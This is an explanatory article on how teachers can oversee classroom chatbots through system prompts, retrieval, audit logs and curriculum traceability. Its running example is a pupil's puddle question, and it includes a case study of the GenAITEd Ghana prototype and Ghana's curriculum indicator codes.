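# Keeping teachers in control of classroom AI: curriculum traceability, audit logs and semi-automated prompting

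## What it means for a teacher to stay in control of classroom AI

Most classroom AI is now generative AI, which produces new text, images or speech on request. Pupils ask it questions, and teachers use it to draft lessons, write worksheets and comment on pupils' work. In *Will It Teach as Intended?*, Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that teachers need the power to adjust or override what a chatbot does because they bear the legal and professional responsibility for pupils' learning, safety and well-being. Educators use the term "teacher-in-the-loop" for an arrangement in which a teacher can set, check, change or stop what an AI system gives to learners.

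The phrase "in control of classroom AI" can describe a teacher who reads every answer before a pupil sees it, or one who wrote a paragraph of instructions in September and has not checked the system since. Whether those instructions give the teacher control depends on how the software uses them to produce answers, and on what the teacher can see and do afterwards.

### Who uses it

About six in ten US teachers use AI, and the number has stopped growing. In a poll of 590 teachers by the *Education Week* research centre between August and October 2026, 62% said they use it in class, compared with 61% in 2025 and 34% in 2023 (Langreo, 2026, *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*). Gallup's figure for the last school year is 59% of school educators (Brenan, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*). Fewer teachers use AI regularly. *Most Teachers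 Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Ash and Senseman) cites earlier research in which only three in ten used it at least weekly.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, found a much higher figure than these, with 85% of teachers having used AI in 2024–25, according to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026). This figure is for an earlier year than the others, so growth in use cannot explain the gap, which probably comes from whom the pollsters asked and what they counted as use. Outside the US the numbers can be much lower. Jagran Josh's *JanAI Report 2026* found that 26% of government school teachers in four Indian states use AI regularly. They use it on their own phones, even where the school has no computer lab, so controls built into a school's own platform do not cover that use.

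Pupils' use of AI is still rising. RAND, a US research organisation, found that the share of students using AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% that December, though its sample includes college students (eSchool News, *Student use of AI for homework rises*, 2026). Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) puts the share of US teenagers using AI for schoolwork at 70%. Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* puts high school use as high as 84% by mid-2025, and reports that the evidence does not yet show whether AI use helps pupils learn.

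### From a pupil's question to an answer

When a nine-year-old asks the class chatbot where a puddle goes when it dries, the reply comes from a language model, a program that calculates which words are likely to come next in a text. It adds a word or part of a word, then repeats the calculation on the longer text until the reply is complete. Developers train the model to do this on enormous quantities of writing. Unless someone connects it to other sources, it cannot look anything up and relies on the patterns it learned in training.

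In the tool that Riahi and colleagues built for middle school teachers, the teacher fills in two boxes, Purpose and Rules, in ordinary language. For the puddle lesson, the purpose might be to help nine-year-olds explain evaporation, and a rule might be to ask what the pupil saw before explaining anything. Each time the pupil sends a question, the software copies both texts into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message and that the user usually does not see. The software then adds the earlier conversation and the pupil's question, and the model uses all of this to write its reply.

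A teacher can also upload documents. The software then uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds relevant passages in the chosen documents and gives them to the model to answer from. Riahi and colleagues' tool cuts each file into pieces of 1,000 characters. Neighbouring pieces overlap by 200 characters, so a sentence cut off at the edge of one has a good chance of appearing whole in the other. A second, smaller model converts each piece into a list of 384 numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. It converts the pupil's question in the same way, and the software looks for the pieces whose numbers are closest. A question about a drying puddle can therefore retrieve a textbook paragraph headed "Evaporation", even though the pupil never typed that word. The software searches the documents only when File Search is switched on. Otherwise the model answers from its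 training and the system prompt.

The model receives the teacher's rules as text, in the same input as the pupil's question. The rules can make some replies more or less likely, but they cannot rule any out.

### What can go wrong

Controls on classroom AI address three separate harms: content that is wrong or off the curriculum, pupils handing over their thinking, and unsafe conversations.

Suppose the chatbot replies that the Sun boils the puddle and the steam floats up to make clouds. The sentence reads well but is false, because water evaporates from a puddle far below boiling point. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes such errors partly to how developers test models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of doubt, a model with a one-in-five chance of guessing right averages 0.2 points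 by guessing and none by abstaining. Developers tune their models to do well on tests like this, so the models keep guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, which encourages the same behaviour. A confident tone is therefore poor evidence that an answer is right, but a nine-year-old has little else to judge by.

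A good current model would probably explain the puddle correctly, since many textbooks and websites explain evaporation. The risk of error is greater with facts that rarely appear in training text, such as a local custom or one exam board's wording of a definition.

An answer can be correct and still not fit the lesson. Official curricula are divided into numbered statements, and the smallest of these, the curriculum indicator, describes one thing a pupil should know or be able to do. If the indicator for a class asks pupils to link the speed of evaporation with temperature, a correct paragraph on hydrogen bonds and vapour pressure won't help them. The model was trained on writing for many ages and countries, and without instructions or documents it has no information about which class the answer is for.

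A chatbot's reply can also be too helpful. A teacher may have planned for pupils to chalk a line round a puddle every half hour and work out for themselves what is happening. If the chatbot explains evaporation in its first reply, it spoils the exercise, even though the answer is accurate. Riahi and colleagues use the term "benevolence bias" for this tendency to give answers away when the chatbot's role is to guide. The corresponding problem among pupils is over-reliance, which means accepting AI output without the checking or thinking that the task requires.

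Pupils and teachers both worry that AI harms critical thinking. *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills* (Prothero, 2026) reports that in RAND's surveys the share of US pupils who fear AI is harming their critical thinking rose from 48% to 68% in middle school and from 55% to 65% in high school. Most teachers in an NPR/Ipsos poll share the concern, according to *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (Gaines, 2026). These figures measure worry, not harm. Common Sense Media says that nearly two-thirds of teenagers who use AI hand over critical thinking, but that count covers everyone who gets an answer from AI, including the 35% of users who improve it with what they know. In addition, 66% of users say that AI helps them understand the work. The 25% who use the answer as it stands are a clearer case of handing over critical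 thinking.

A conversation can be unsafe even when the science in it is correct. A pupil might type that she watched the puddle all evening because she did not want to go home. If the chatbot only explains evaporation, it follows the curriculum but misses a possible sign of trouble at home that her teacher would have noticed. Pupils may also disclose private details or receive material unfit for their age. Dealing with one of the three harms may do nothing about the others. Tying every answer to the textbook will not stop a pupil from copying it out, and a chatbot that asks good questions can still mishandle a disclosure.

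### Before, during and after the answer

A teacher can influence the puddle answer at three points. The first is before the pupil asks, when the teacher sets the topic, the age group, the approved documents, and whether the chatbot may give full solutions or only hints. In *ELEVATE*, Stacchio, Giordano and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype tutor that keeps all of these settings, along with safety filters and lists of requests to refuse, in a separate layer that only teachers and other authorised staff can change. They measured how quickly it responds on ordinary computers and phones, and chose not to evaluate learning.

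Teachers do not always use the controls they have. In *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026), only 29.8% of the prompts that teachers wrote for their classes explicitly restricted the AI. This may be because the teachers knew that the platform's system prompt already barred the AI from giving direct final answers.

A person can still redirect an AI's answer while it is being produced. In semi-automated prompting, the system asks guiding questions, offers options and has the user confirm its summary before it generates anything. An approval gate holds the finished output until someone accepts, edits or rejects it. A teacher watching live conversations can also interrupt one that is going badly. This is the only stage at which a teacher can see the actual words in time to change what the pupil learns from them. Some systems, including GenAITEd Ghana, a prototype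 for teacher education, combine several of these controls.

Afterwards the teacher can read the records. The simplest is the chat log, the text of the conversation. An audit log is a fuller, time-stamped record, protected against later change, from which someone can reconstruct both the answer and what people did about it. By then the pupil has already read that the Sun boils puddles, so the teacher can only correct the idea in the next lesson. The teacher can also find patterns across the records that no single conversation reveals, such as a dozen pupils who all believe that the water soaks into the tarmac.

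Reading one two-minute chat log for each student in a class of thirty takes a teacher an hour. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025) describes a product, Colleague AI, meant to reduce this time. It gives teachers a short summary of each conversation and a list of the class's most common questions and confusions, with the full chat logs still available. However, a summary can leave out important details, such as a student's remark about not wanting to go home.

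### What a class of thirty demands

Setting a chatbot's rules in advance takes the same work for thirty pupils as for three. The 27 teachers in Riahi and colleagues' workshops had a 20-minute introduction and then about an hour to explore the tool and to configure and test their chatbots. Replies matched the teachers' rules in only 70.4% of cases and their stated purpose in 59.3%. Because the teachers were trying out their own chatbots, these figures are weak evidence of how the chatbots would respond to pupils actively trying to extract the answer. A badly worded rule also fails for the whole class at once, and the teacher may not find out until pupils hand in their exercise books.

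Rules also don't apply outside the school's own tool. In Common Sense Media's survey, 44% of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork had encountered a block on a school network or device, and 59% of those switched to a personal one. About a quarter of all these users have therefore used AI where no teacher has set any rules.

Supervising pupils' AI conversations with the power to step in takes attention during the lesson, when a teacher has least to spare. If a glance at one conversation takes ten seconds, checking a class of 30 takes five minutes. In a half-hour activity, checking every conversation twice would leave the teacher twenty minutes for teaching. Supervising a whole class therefore requires software that picks out the conversations worth opening, and the teacher has to rely on its choices.

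Approving every output gives the teacher the tightest control, but it is also the first form of control to become impossible. If each pupil in a class of 30 sends six messages in half an hour, the chatbot produces 180 replies. At fifteen seconds a reply, the teacher would need 45 minutes to read them all, with pupils waiting throughout. Approval makes more sense where one output serves many pupils, such as a worksheet or a set of questions on evaporation that the teacher reads once.

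Teachers who use AI still have to check and correct what it produces. EdSurge's *Why a Teacher in the Loop Isn’t Optional in the Classroom* describes a study in which seven maths teachers with 521 pupils in total used ChatGPT to fit word problems to their pupils' interests and repeatedly had to fix the results. Candace Walkington of Southern Methodist University, who led the study, said that the effort had not shrunk in three years, even with training. Dangol, Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Relief or displacement?*, also count refining prompts and verifying outputs as new work for teachers. In Brenan's figures, 64% of teachers who use AI still say that it freed time for the parts of the job that matter most to them. But checking takes up some of that time, and teachers who are short of time can save more by checking less.

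## One complete system, GenAITEd Ghana

*GenAITEd Ghana* (Nyaaba, Kyeremeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype chatbot system for Ghana's Colleges of Education, which train teachers. The system combines semi-automated prompting, audit logs and teacher oversight with curriculum traceability, the ability to trace an AI answer back to the curriculum indicator and source passage it rests on. The "teachers" here are college lecturers and the learners are adults, so the work does not show how children would use the system.

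The project follows design science, a method in which researchers build something and test whether it works. Nyaaba and colleagues chose it because they wanted to test the technology rather than measure learning. *Glocalizing Generative AI in Education for the Global South* (Nyaaba, 2025) describes a simpler predecessor, a customised version of ChatGPT for Ghanaian student teachers. In a September blog post, *Building Responsible AI Capacity in African Education* (Nyaaba, 2026), the lead author still calls GenAITEd Ghana a prototype and reports no college using it routinely.

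### One question, step by step

The system needs the curriculum in a form that software can search. Nyaaba and colleagues split the official syllabuses, from the early grades to junior high school, into records with six fields: subject, grade level, strand (a broad theme), sub-strand (a topic within it), core competency and learning indicator, which is the curriculum indicator. The syllabuses are approved by the National Council for Curriculum and Assessment (NaCCA), the state curriculum body.

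Suppose a student teacher is about to teach nine-year-olds about evaporation, and she types, "How do I explain where a puddle goes?" The software first identifies the kind of help she wants and what her wording implies. It then searches the curriculum records by keyword and by meaning, and picks the subject, grade, competency and indicator that fit best. Next, it puts that indicator into a prompt template, along with Ghanaian names, situations, proverbs and classroom terms.

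The software sends the finished prompt to a language model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. It can switch to Anthropic's Claude or to models available through Groq or Hugging Face, depending on the length of the prompt, the cost and the speed. Two student teachers who ask the same question could therefore get answers from different models. The reply comes back as text, speech or structured data, and the software stores a record of the exchange.

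Every later step depends on the result of the curriculum search. If the software picks an indicator for an older class, the model receives the wrong target and may write a fluent answer for the wrong lesson. Some questions may have no good match. The indicators describe what pupils should learn, so they probably don't cover a student teacher's question about how to keep order in a class of sixty. Nyaaba and colleagues do not explain what the software does when no indicator fits.

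When the student teacher talks instead of typing, a speech recognition program transcribes her words before the search begins, so a misheard word could also lead to the wrong indicator. The system is meant to handle Twi, Dagbani and Ewe as well as English. Nyaaba and colleagues report an average response time of about 1.8 seconds, but not how many words the system gets wrong in any of these languages.

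### Two layers of prompts

The first layer consists of system prompts, which the builders wrote and stored in separate files and which run in the background of every conversation. The master file sets the boundaries between teacher and AI, the ethical limits and the tone. Another file adapts the instructions to the grade, subject and local culture, and others control the format of answers, the pacing of speech and the use of web searches. The second layer is semi-automated prompting, with guiding questions based on the curriculum.

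Nyaaba and colleagues write that the system prompts "enforce" curriculum boundaries, but a system prompt, like a teacher's rules, cannot make any reply impossible. They also mention "guardrail firewalls" around the chatbots but do not describe what these block or how. A separate filter that checked each reply would be a stronger control than an instruction.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue in the second layer triggers a new curriculum search. The student teacher might correct the chatbot's summary of her request to say that she wants a practical activity for a younger class. A new search after that correction could replace a badly matched indicator. If the software searches only once, on her first vague question, the wrong indicator would stay in the prompt and in the record.

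### Who can see and change what

Each user logs in as a Teacher, a Student Teacher or an Administrator, and the server checks this role before giving access to any part of the system. Teachers get the curriculum-based assistants, dashboards of their students' performance, and shared workspaces. They can also create their own chatbots, which Nyaaba and colleagues call agents, by choosing a subject and grade, ethical boundaries, a tone and a voice. Student teachers use the agents to plan lessons, reflect on their work and practise teaching in short sessions. Administrators manage the accounts, the activity logs and the stored prompts.

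A lecturer can therefore shape an agent, but administrators control its underlying instructions. They also manage the logs, and Nyaaba and colleagues describe no safeguard that would stop an administrator from altering an entry. A college would need one to use these logs to settle a dispute.

Lecturers supervise conversations through groups. When a lecturer creates a group, the server generates a passkey that admits anyone who has it. Up to five people can talk to the same agent at once, by text or voice. Student teachers can also set up study groups, and a lecturer can join these, read the conversation history and correct misconceptions as they arise. Afterwards, the lecturer can open transcripts, voice recordings and participation figures in a panel called My Students.

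The lecturer can in principle access any group, but a class of 30 would fill six groups, and a lecturer correcting a misconception in one of them is not reading the other five.

### What the system records

The software stores the text and audio of each dialogue, with timestamps, in a database table named "conversations". Nyaaba and colleagues list seven more fields. The last column here shows what each might contain for the puddle question.

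| Field | What it stores | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| conversation_id | A unique number for the dialogue | 4172 |
| user_role | Teacher, Student Teacher or Administrator | Student Teacher |
| input_mode | Voice or text | Text |
| curriculum_reference | The strand, sub-strand and learning indicator | The indicator on evaporation |
| model_used | The company and version of the model | OpenAI, GPT-4 Turbo |
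| latency_ms | The response time in milliseconds | 1,800 |
| feedback_rating | User satisfaction and "pedagogical accuracy" | 4 |

The curriculum reference is the most useful of these fields for traceability, because a lecturer can compare the reply with the indicator it was meant to serve. However, the reference only shows which indicator the software matched to the question, so it would still be correct if the model wrote that the Sun boils the puddle. The list also has no field for a source passage or web page, although the system can search the web.

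The rating has a different problem. It combines two judgements in one number, so a student teacher who likes a clear but wrong explanation will probably rate it highly. The list also doesn't include whether a lecturer read, corrected or rejected a reply, which a full audit log would need.

### How Nyaaba and colleagues tested it

In the first part of the evaluation, testers simulated use by logging in as teachers and student teachers, switching on the curriculum for a given college, year and semester, creating agents and groups, and holding conversations by text and voice. Nyaaba and colleagues rate five of nine features as fully functional: the curriculum link, customised agents, passkey groups, text conversation and voice conversation. Copying a lecturer's voice did not work reliably. Video generation was only an early prototype, and the team had planned images of the lecturer but not tested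 them.

Nyaaba and colleagues report that the system "consistently mapped" questions to the right NaCCA indicators, but give neither the number of questions nor the share it matched correctly. This is the main gap in the evaluation, because curriculum traceability depends on that match. To measure accuracy, curriculum specialists could choose the right indicator for a few hundred real questions without seeing the system's choice, and the researchers could count how often the two agreed. They do cite a figure of this kind for another African tool, Kwame for Science, which achieved 87.2% "top-three accuracy" on about 1,500 student questions over eight months.

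Long-term conversation history was another weak point. The system stored conversations by session, and retrieval across several days was not fully developed. Although the design described an archive, a lecturer could not count on finding Monday's conversations on Friday.

For the second part, Nyaaba and colleagues compared the design with policy documents from UNESCO, the OECD and the African Union on transparency, fairness, privacy, accountability and human-centred teaching. Their matrix lists the features meant to meet each policy expectation, such as "audit logs" and "curriculum traceability" under accountability. This comparison can identify requirements that no feature addresses, but it cannot measure how well a feature works. The logs count in full towards accountability, even though the same evaluation found that lecturers could not reliably search them over several days.

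The third part was written feedback from five teacher educators, including a former dean and a head of department. All five considered the system strongly aligned with the national curriculum. It is unclear whether they used the system or only watched a demonstration. Nyaaba and colleagues write in their account of the procedure that the experts "interacted with the system", but in their account of the analysis they write that the five reviewed a recorded demonstration.

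Someone watching a recording of the system sees only the questions that the people in it chose to ask, and can't ask it an awkward question or try to push it off the curriculum. If the experts only watched, their approval is evidence that the idea appeals to experienced educators and that the demonstration went well.

Nobody measured whether student teachers learned more, taught better or relied on the system too much. Nyaaba and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study long-term use or learning.

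### What the experts warned about

The experts were enthusiastic but also raised objections. One lecturer feared that student teachers "may depend too heavily on AI agents for guidance" and so lose practice in reflection, professional judgement and dealing with people. Another warned of a "risk of loss of human judgment", since teaching also requires an understanding of pupils' emotional, social and cultural lives. Over-reliance is especially worrying in student teachers because those who get used to accepting lesson plans without checking them may be poorly prepared to catch an AI's mistakes once they have their own classes.

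Three of the five worried about the agents that lecturers build. One wrote that someone with little knowledge of customisation could produce "a poorly configured AI that provides incorrect responses to users". Another expected quality to depend on the lecturer's input and judgement, and wanted people to review the outputs. The third expected uneven quality and possible bias. The mismatches between rules and replies in Riahi and colleagues' workshops support this concern. The evaluation of GenAITEd Ghana did not test a badly configured agent, so it does not show whether the system prompts would limit the damage.

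### The apps that Ghana's schools already use

Ghana's Ministry of Education has brought a simpler kind of AI to far more people. At the start of October 2025, it announced a national rollout of subject-specific apps for senior high schools, intended to support more than 68,000 teachers and 1.4 million learners (Osei, 2025). NaCCA staff built the apps on a platform from Playlab, a US non-profit. Teachers use them to plan lessons and write assessments from the official curriculum and teacher manuals. A teacher might tell an app that she has a 60-minute lesson in a farming community and too few tables and chairs, and ask for outdoor activities.

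Nyaaba and colleagues criticise these apps for depending on outside commercial platforms. GenAITEd Ghana has its own server and database, but it sends most of its prompts to OpenAI, an outside company.

The apps offer a teacher fewer controls than the prototype's design, but their output normally goes to a teacher first. She can read a lesson plan and reject it before it affects any pupil. How well this protects pupils depends on how carefully she reads and how often the apps are wrong.

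The public evidence on accuracy consists of a testing rule and a survey. Asamoah, in *Ghana Charts a Bold Path for Ethical AI in Education*, reports that each app had to be at least 80% accurate over 20 consecutive tests before it could move to the next stage of review. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, reports a looser rule, under which only 80% of the apps had to reach that standard. Even under the stricter rule, an app could pass with four wrong answers out of 20. Twenty tests also give only a rough estimate, since an app that scored 16 could have a true accuracy between about 58% and 92%.

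In the survey, 71 teachers tried the apps in over 30 subjects. Both outlets report that 95% found lesson planning significantly faster, 93% planned to keep using the apps and 99% found no errors. If all 71 answered the question about errors, only one found any. The two accounts are so similar that they probably rest on one official source, so the second adds little confirmation.

A teacher's report that planning went faster is reasonable evidence, because she knows roughly how long it usually takes her. A report of no errors is much weaker, because it covers only the errors she noticed. Neither outlet states how many outputs each teacher examined or whether she compared them with the official manual. If the apps had only just met the 80% standard and each teacher had checked five outputs thoroughly, about two-thirds of the teachers would have found at least one error. Either the apps were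 far better than the rule required or many teachers did not check much, and the survey cannot show which. With 71 teachers spread over more than 30 subjects, it also has only about two opinions on each app.

Teachers are also likely to miss errors where they are least sure of the material. In its *Ghanaian Languages Professional Learning Community Handbook Year Two*, written for teachers' weekly training meetings, the Ministry reports that the regional examinations council visited schools and found teachers generally competent at setting easier assessment tasks but less so at the two most demanding levels. The Ministry recommends the app for help with all levels, then suggests asking the same app to explain why a task belongs at a demanding level. A teacher who cannot judge the task may not be able to judge the explanation either, and the app can produce a plausible explanation for a badly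 set task.

Elsewhere in the handbook the Ministry gives better advice on checking. It tells teachers always to confirm what the app provides against their Teacher Manual, and to treat the official documents as their primary source. It also sets out three ways to report a fault:

- A school administrator with several problems can email Playlab, which aims to respond within 24 hours.
- An individual teacher can fill in a feedback form from the app's menu, with a response expected within 24 to 48 hours.
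- Anyone who sees a biased, inaccurate or inappropriate message can press a flag button beside it in the chat.

The app then marks the flagged message in the user's activity record and hides its text until someone chooses to show it. For recurring faults, the Ministry suggests revising the app or contacting Playlab again. The guide does not explain who decides whether an answer was wrong, or how other teachers who received the same answer would find out. If a wrong definition has already gone into fifty lesson plans, a flag may lead to a fix in the app but leave the error in those plans.

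Reports collected this way could still become better evidence than the survey, because they come from ordinary use and each points to a particular message. Curriculum specialists could check the flagged messages to see which complaints were justified. They would also need to check a random sample of messages that nobody flagged, since few complaints could mean that the apps are accurate or that teachers have stopped looking for errors.

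## Tracing an answer to a point in the curriculum

To produce a curriculum reference like the one GenAITEd Ghana stores, software has to hold the curriculum in searchable form, match the question to an indicator, find passages in approved sources and keep the answer close to those passages. If any of these steps goes wrong, the reference still looks correct.

### How Ghana numbers its science curriculum

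NaCCA (2019) divides its science curriculum for the first three years of primary school into strands and sub-strands. Each sub-strand has content standards, which set out the knowledge, skill or attitude that pupils should reach by a given stage. Each standard has indicators, which NaCCA treats as the minimum for the year, and exemplars, which suggest classroom activities.

Every indicator has a code that gives its place. The puddle question comes very close to B1.2.1.3.1:

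| Part of the code | Level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | Class | Basic 1, the first year of primary school |
| 2 | Strand | Cycles |
| 1 | Sub-strand | Earth Science |
| 3 | Content standard | How evaporation, condensation, transpiration and rain contribute to the water cycle |
| 1 | Indicator | "Observe the disappearance of mist and pools of water after it rains" |

Basic 1 pupils are usually about six, so this indicator is not meant for the nine-year-old who asked where a puddle goes. Software that matches only on words or meaning could easily choose it, because its wording is so close to the question. The software needs to get the pupil's class from another source, such as the school login, and should search only the indicators for that class.

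Each indicator also contains an action word for what pupils should be able to do, which here is "observe". In the exemplars, pupils watch mist and pools disappear after rain and predict where the water has gone, and the teacher helps them understand that it evaporates. A chatbot that explains evaporation at once is on the topic of B1.2.1.3.1 but skips the observing and predicting. A teacher would not be able to tell this from the code beside the reply.

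Some questions match more than one point in the curriculum. Basic 1 pupils also learn, in the sub-strand on materials, that heating or cooling can change a substance from one state to another (B1.1.2.2). A drying puddle is an example of that too, so a system that keeps only one reference per answer has to leave out one of the two.

### From a printed document to data

NaCCA published the curriculum as a document for people to read, and it contains small mistakes that a teacher would hardly notice. The overview table numbers the strand Cycles as 3, but the headings and codes number it as 2. The rest of the table doesn't match the codes either. For example, strand 5 is Forces and Energy in the table but Humans and the Environment in the codes. A program that read the codes and took the strand names from the table would file an indicator on brushing teeth under Forces and Energy, and would find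 no strand for the puddle indicator.

Some codes contain stray spaces, so an exact search can miss them. The Earth Science pages for Basic 1 appear twice, so one indicator could take up two places in a shortlist. The code that NaCCA uses to explain the numbering, B3.2.4.1.2, seems to match no real indicator, because it would belong to a fourth sub-strand of Cycles, and Cycles has only two. Whoever loads the curriculum can correct these errors by hand, but each project that starts from the printed version has to do it again.

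A shared format would let one body do the work for everyone. 1EdTech, which sets technical standards for educational software, has published one in its *Competencies and Academic Standards Exchange (CASE) Service Version 1.1* (2025). It wants CASE to replace learning standards published as PDFs, web pages and spreadsheets. A CASE file describes the curriculum as a whole, then lists each statement as a separate item. Associations connect items to a parent in the same curriculum or to a statement in a different one. Each item also has a globally unique identifier, a string of characters that no other item shares.

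The identifier matters because one printed code can stand for two statements. In NaCCA's illustration of the numbering, B3.1.1.1.1 is the code for grouping living things into plants and animals by their physical features. In Cambridge University Press' *Essential Primary Science 3 Teachers Guide*, written for Ghana, the same code appears beside an indicator about classifying them by their life processes. A teacher who saw only the code next to an AI answer could look it up and find either statement. In CASE, the two statements could have separate identifiers, and if a ministry revised its curriculum, an association could link the old statement to its replacement.

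CASE does not check what people put into it, however. An indicator filed under the wrong strand would still have a valid identifier and would reach every tool that downloaded the file.

### Matching a question to an indicator

Researchers call attaching an indicator to a question, worksheet or test item "tagging". The best recent measurements come from test items. *Scaling Item-to-Standard Alignment with Large Language Models* (Karimi-Malekabadi, Razavi and Powers, 2025) starts with 3,011 maths and reading items for US pupils from kindergarten to Grade 5. Experts had already matched each item to one skill statement, the equivalent of an indicator.

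The researchers then paired every item with three wrong skills: one from the other subject, one from a different part of the same subject, and one closely related to the correct skill. For a question about finding a fraction on a number line, the closely related skill was writing whole numbers as fractions. This gave 12,044 pairs, three-quarters of them wrong. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to label each pair "aligned" or "misaligned".

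In their abstract, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues report that the model classified about 83–94% of cases correctly, but their results give the same numbers as F1 scores, a different measure. F1 combines precision, here the share of flagged pairs that were wrong, with recall, the share of all wrong pairs that the model flagged. It is calculated as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

F1 can make a model look better than it is when most of the pairs are misaligned. A program that labelled every pair "misaligned" would have a precision of 75% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of about 86%. GPT-4o-mini's lowest F1, for Grade 3 reading, was 83%.

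The separate error rates are more useful. In kindergarten maths, the model accepted 90% of the correct pairs but caught only 77% of the wrong ones. This may be partly because the prompt told it not to label an item "misaligned" without clear evidence. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues consider a missed mismatch the worse error because it can affect what a pupil learns, while a wrongly flagged item only waits for review.

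A real collection of lessons or questions would contain far fewer mistakes than this test set. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have the wrong tag. At the kindergarten maths rates, the model would catch about 38 of them and also flag 95 correct ones. Fewer than three in ten flagged items would be real mistakes, so a teacher might soon stop checking them.

Checking a tag is also easier than choosing one. When the model had to pick the right skill from the whole list for a grade and subject, it still did well in maths but less well in reading, where the skills overlap more in meaning. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues then had software shortlist the skills by similarity of meaning before the model chose. The right skill was among the top five more than 95% of the time. That is enough for a teacher choosing from five suggestions, but a chatbot that silently uses one indicator must get the first choice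 right.

The same caution applies to the 87.2% top-three accuracy of Kwame for Science, which dates from 2024. Top-three accuracy counts a question as a success if any of the three highest-ranked results is right. Nyaaba and colleagues add that the tool had 750 users in 32 countries, 15 of them in Africa, but they don't state how many of the students' questions the accuracy figure covers or how often the first result was right. The figure is an early result from a tool built to find answers and does not measure whether software can find the right indicator.

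Classroom results could be better or worse than those Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues reported. GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes. But each of these items was written to test one skill, while a pupil's question can be vague or cover several. All three researchers work at Edmentum, which sells learning software, so they have a commercial interest in tagging that works.

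*From Learning Resources to Competencies* (2026), a paper on tagging university course materials, cites earlier findings that models do better with widely used frameworks than with local ones. Performance on local frameworks often drops unless developers give the model the framework's text or adapt the model to it. A tool for Ghana should therefore give the model the curriculum indicators instead of relying on what it learned about them in training.

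### Finding the passages

Once the software has an indicator, it searches for passages to base its answer on. A search by meaning, like the one in Riahi and colleagues' tool, does not account for students' level. A paragraph on evaporation written for 17-year-olds is very similar in meaning to one for nine-year-olds, and may rank higher because it is more detailed.

*CHSR-RRF* (2026) proposes a curriculum gate for AI tutors in Cameroon, where pupils sit O-Level examinations and later A-Levels. The gate restricts the tutor's search to passages that suit the pupil's course. Without it, a tutor can pull A-Level material into an O-Level answer unnoticed, and the error can't be identified from the pupil's test score. Well-known retrieval methods rank passages by relevance but don't check whether a passage is allowed. Commercial tutors such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo may apply similar limits, but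 outside researchers cannot see them.

Within the permitted passages, the software can search by both keyword and meaning, then merge the two ranked lists. The RRF in the title of *CHSR-RRF* stands for reciprocal rank fusion, which typically gives a passage 1 ÷ (60 + its rank) points for each list and adds the points. A passage that comes first by meaning but shares no keywords with the question gets 1/61, or about 0.016. A passage that comes fifth on both lists gets 2/65, or about 0.031, so it ranks higher.

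A gate depends on the passages having correct tags. Cambridge University Press prints the indicator code beside each lesson in its guide, so software can copy it along with the text. A teacher's own worksheet usually has no code, so a person has to add one, or a model does, with the error rates described above.

Similarity search also returns the closest passages even when none of them is relevant. A system can guard against this by refusing to answer when the passages cover too little of the request. *TeachMateGPT* (2026), a system that writes science assessments from Bangladesh's national curriculum, does this. When it combined keyword search with search by meaning, it refused 12.5% of requests and had a "coverage ratio" of 0.724. With search by meaning alone, it refused 31.3% and the ratio fell to 0.618. The keyword search probably helped because the Bangla text, scanned from textbooks,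 contained recognition errors.

These percentages exactly match two and five refusals out of 16, so the test may have been small. Removing the check reduced refusals but made the system less safe. A refusal is a minor problem for a teacher who is preparing a test and can open the textbook herself, but a pupil working alone may ask another chatbot.

### Writing the answer and attaching the reference

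The model then writes a reply from the question, the indicator and the passages. The reply can still leave the passages out, distort them or mix in material from the model's training. Adding passages can even make answers worse. *Towards an Efficient, Customizable, and Accessible AI Tutor* (2025) tested three very small models on multiple-choice biology questions, with and without two passages from open textbooks. The largest model answered 41.0% correctly without the passages and 33.0% with them. The other two scored 20–22% either way, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so their scores are weak evidence about the effect of retrieval. Classroom tools normally use far larger models, which would probably make better use of a textbook, but developers still have to test whether adding one improves the answers.

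There are two ways to attach the reference. The software can list the indicator and passages it retrieved, which always exist, but the answer may not be based on them. Alternatively, the model can write a citation after each statement. This gives the teacher something specific to check, but the cited page may not exist or may cover something else.

*On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes CourseChat, a university tutor whose developers distinguish three checks: whether the software selected the right sources, whether each citation leads to a real passage, and whether the explanation is faithful to that passage. A program can easily check that a cited passage exists by looking it up in the database. To check faithfulness, a person or a second model has to compare the explanation with the passage, and the model may make mistakes of its own.

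Errors accumulate across these steps. If the software chose the right indicator 90% of the time, found a suitable passage in 90% of those cases and produced a faithful answer in 90% of what remained, about 73% of answers would be sound at every step, but the unsound answers would carry references too.

The teacher can find the other 27% more easily if the screen shows the class, the wording of the indicator and the sentence from the textbook, because she can compare them with the answer in a few seconds. If it shows only "B1.2.1.3.1", she has to look up the code. *From Learning Resources to Competencies* likewise recommends short extracts of evidence so that instructors can quickly confirm or correct a suggested tag.

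### Three claims behind one reference

A line such as "B1.2.1.3.1, science textbook, page 34" under an answer can suggest to a teacher that the topic is on the curriculum, that the cited passage supports the answer, and that the answer is true. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true. The invented replies below all respond to the puddle question.

| Reply | Cited passage | On the class's curriculum? | Supported by the passage? | True? |
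|---|---|---|---|---|
| The water evaporates into the air. | A textbook page on evaporation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Sun boils the puddle. | The same page | Yes | No | No |
| On bare soil, some of the water soaks in. | The same page | Yes | No | Yes |
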